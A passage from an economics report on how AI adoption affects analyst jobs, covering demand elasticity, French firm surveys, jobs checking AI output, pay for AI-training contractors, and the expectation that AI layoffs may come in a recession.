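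Substitution is the simplest mechanism. In the earlier example based on GDPval, a 400-minute task took 190 minutes of human time if 80% of the AI's work was usable. A firm producing the same number of reports would then need just under half the hours.

It may not want the same number. If reports get cheaper, clients may order more of them, as happened with medical scans. Let *x* be the human time per report as a fraction of what it used to be, here 190 ÷ 400 or 0.475, and suppose that the price falls in the same proportion. Let *e* be the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to price. Total hours of work, compared with before, are then

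*x × x⁻ᵉ = x¹⁻ᵉ*

If the elasticity *e* is 0.5, hours fall by 31%, and if it is 1.5, they rise by 45%. Hours stay the same when *e* is 1, because the extra reports take up exactly the time saved.

All this depends on firms passing the saving on to customers. If prices stay the same, customers have no reason to order more, and hours fall by just over half whatever the elasticity. Genre and Parpais report a survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. The firms expected productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, but no significant fall in their selling prices. This counts against the hope that lower prices will raise demand enough to protect jobs, at least in the near future. The formula fits in-house analysis less well, because that analysis isn't sold. A manager who can get a market study in a day instead of a month might ask for ten,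 even if her company's prices never change.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that French firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020 later increased both sales and employment, and that employment grew even in occupations classed as replaceable by AI. In a euro-area survey, manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth (Banque de France, 2026).

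Neither result shows that analysts' jobs are safe overall. The first predates ChatGPT, and the software of 2017 couldn't write a report. The second records expectations, and a firm that is already growing may have more money to spend on AI. A firm that adopts AI can also grow by taking customers from a competitor that then lays people off, so job gains at such firms need not mean gains across the occupation.

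### Jobs in checking AI output

Checking also creates work. Of the 190 minutes in the example, 110 go to reviewing the AI's version. If a team of 100 analysts kept its output constant, it would shrink to the equivalent of about 48 people, about 28 of them reviewers. So reviewing could easily become the larger part of an analyst's job while the number of analysts halved.

Nobody can say with confidence whether jobs reviewing AI output are growing in number, because the American occupational classification has no category for them. Most of this reviewing seems to be done by people with other job titles. For example, a senior underwriter who spends her mornings reviewing files drafted by software is still counted as an underwriter.

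The most visible new jobs are with companies that train AI. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to teach its software the work of junior bankers. They wrote prompts and built financial models. Mercor, which recruits experts for such work, put its average pay at more than $85 an hour that autumn. These rates are high, but this is contract work with no promise of steady hours, and the client may need less of it once the model improves. Checking a bank's own AI-written valuations is a different job, and there is no comparable pay data for it.

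There are hints in the payroll records that firms value experience more in jobs exposed to AI. Employment rose slightly for workers over 40 in jobs where people use AI as a partner, and older recruits' starting pay rose modestly faster in exposed occupations than in others. Young recruits' pay had no clear link to exposure. This pattern would fit firms paying for judgment, including the judgment needed to check a machine, but the records cannot confirm that because they cover job titles and salaries, not tasks. They also leave out bonuses, which make up much of a banker's pay.

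If experienced staff do the checking, the fall in junior hiring reduces the number of people who could later become checkers, as well as leaving some young people without work. Any shortage would take years to appear. Someone who would have started as a claims trainee in 2024 would probably not have been reviewing difficult claims by 2026.

### Waiting for a recession

The present pattern may not last. Goldman's Joseph Briggs expects AI to displace about one in 11 workers, but thinks most of the layoffs will probably not come until a downturn (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Companies have historically put off automation layoffs until recessions. A manager who kept a team she only half needed in good years may cut it when sales fall, then find she can manage without it when they recover.

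The United States hasn't had a recession since ChatGPT came out, so the payroll data from 2022 to 2026 can't test this. The drop of 6,000 in payrolls in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, was only one weak month.

A downturn could also change who loses out. So far, it has mainly been people trying to get their first analytical job. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that, among workers who have already lost jobs to AI, those aged 35 and over have been hit hardest, and finding new work takes about five weeks longer. Few workers are in this position now. If Briggs is right about the timing, the next recession would add many more, including some of the experienced staff whom firms now rely on to check the software.
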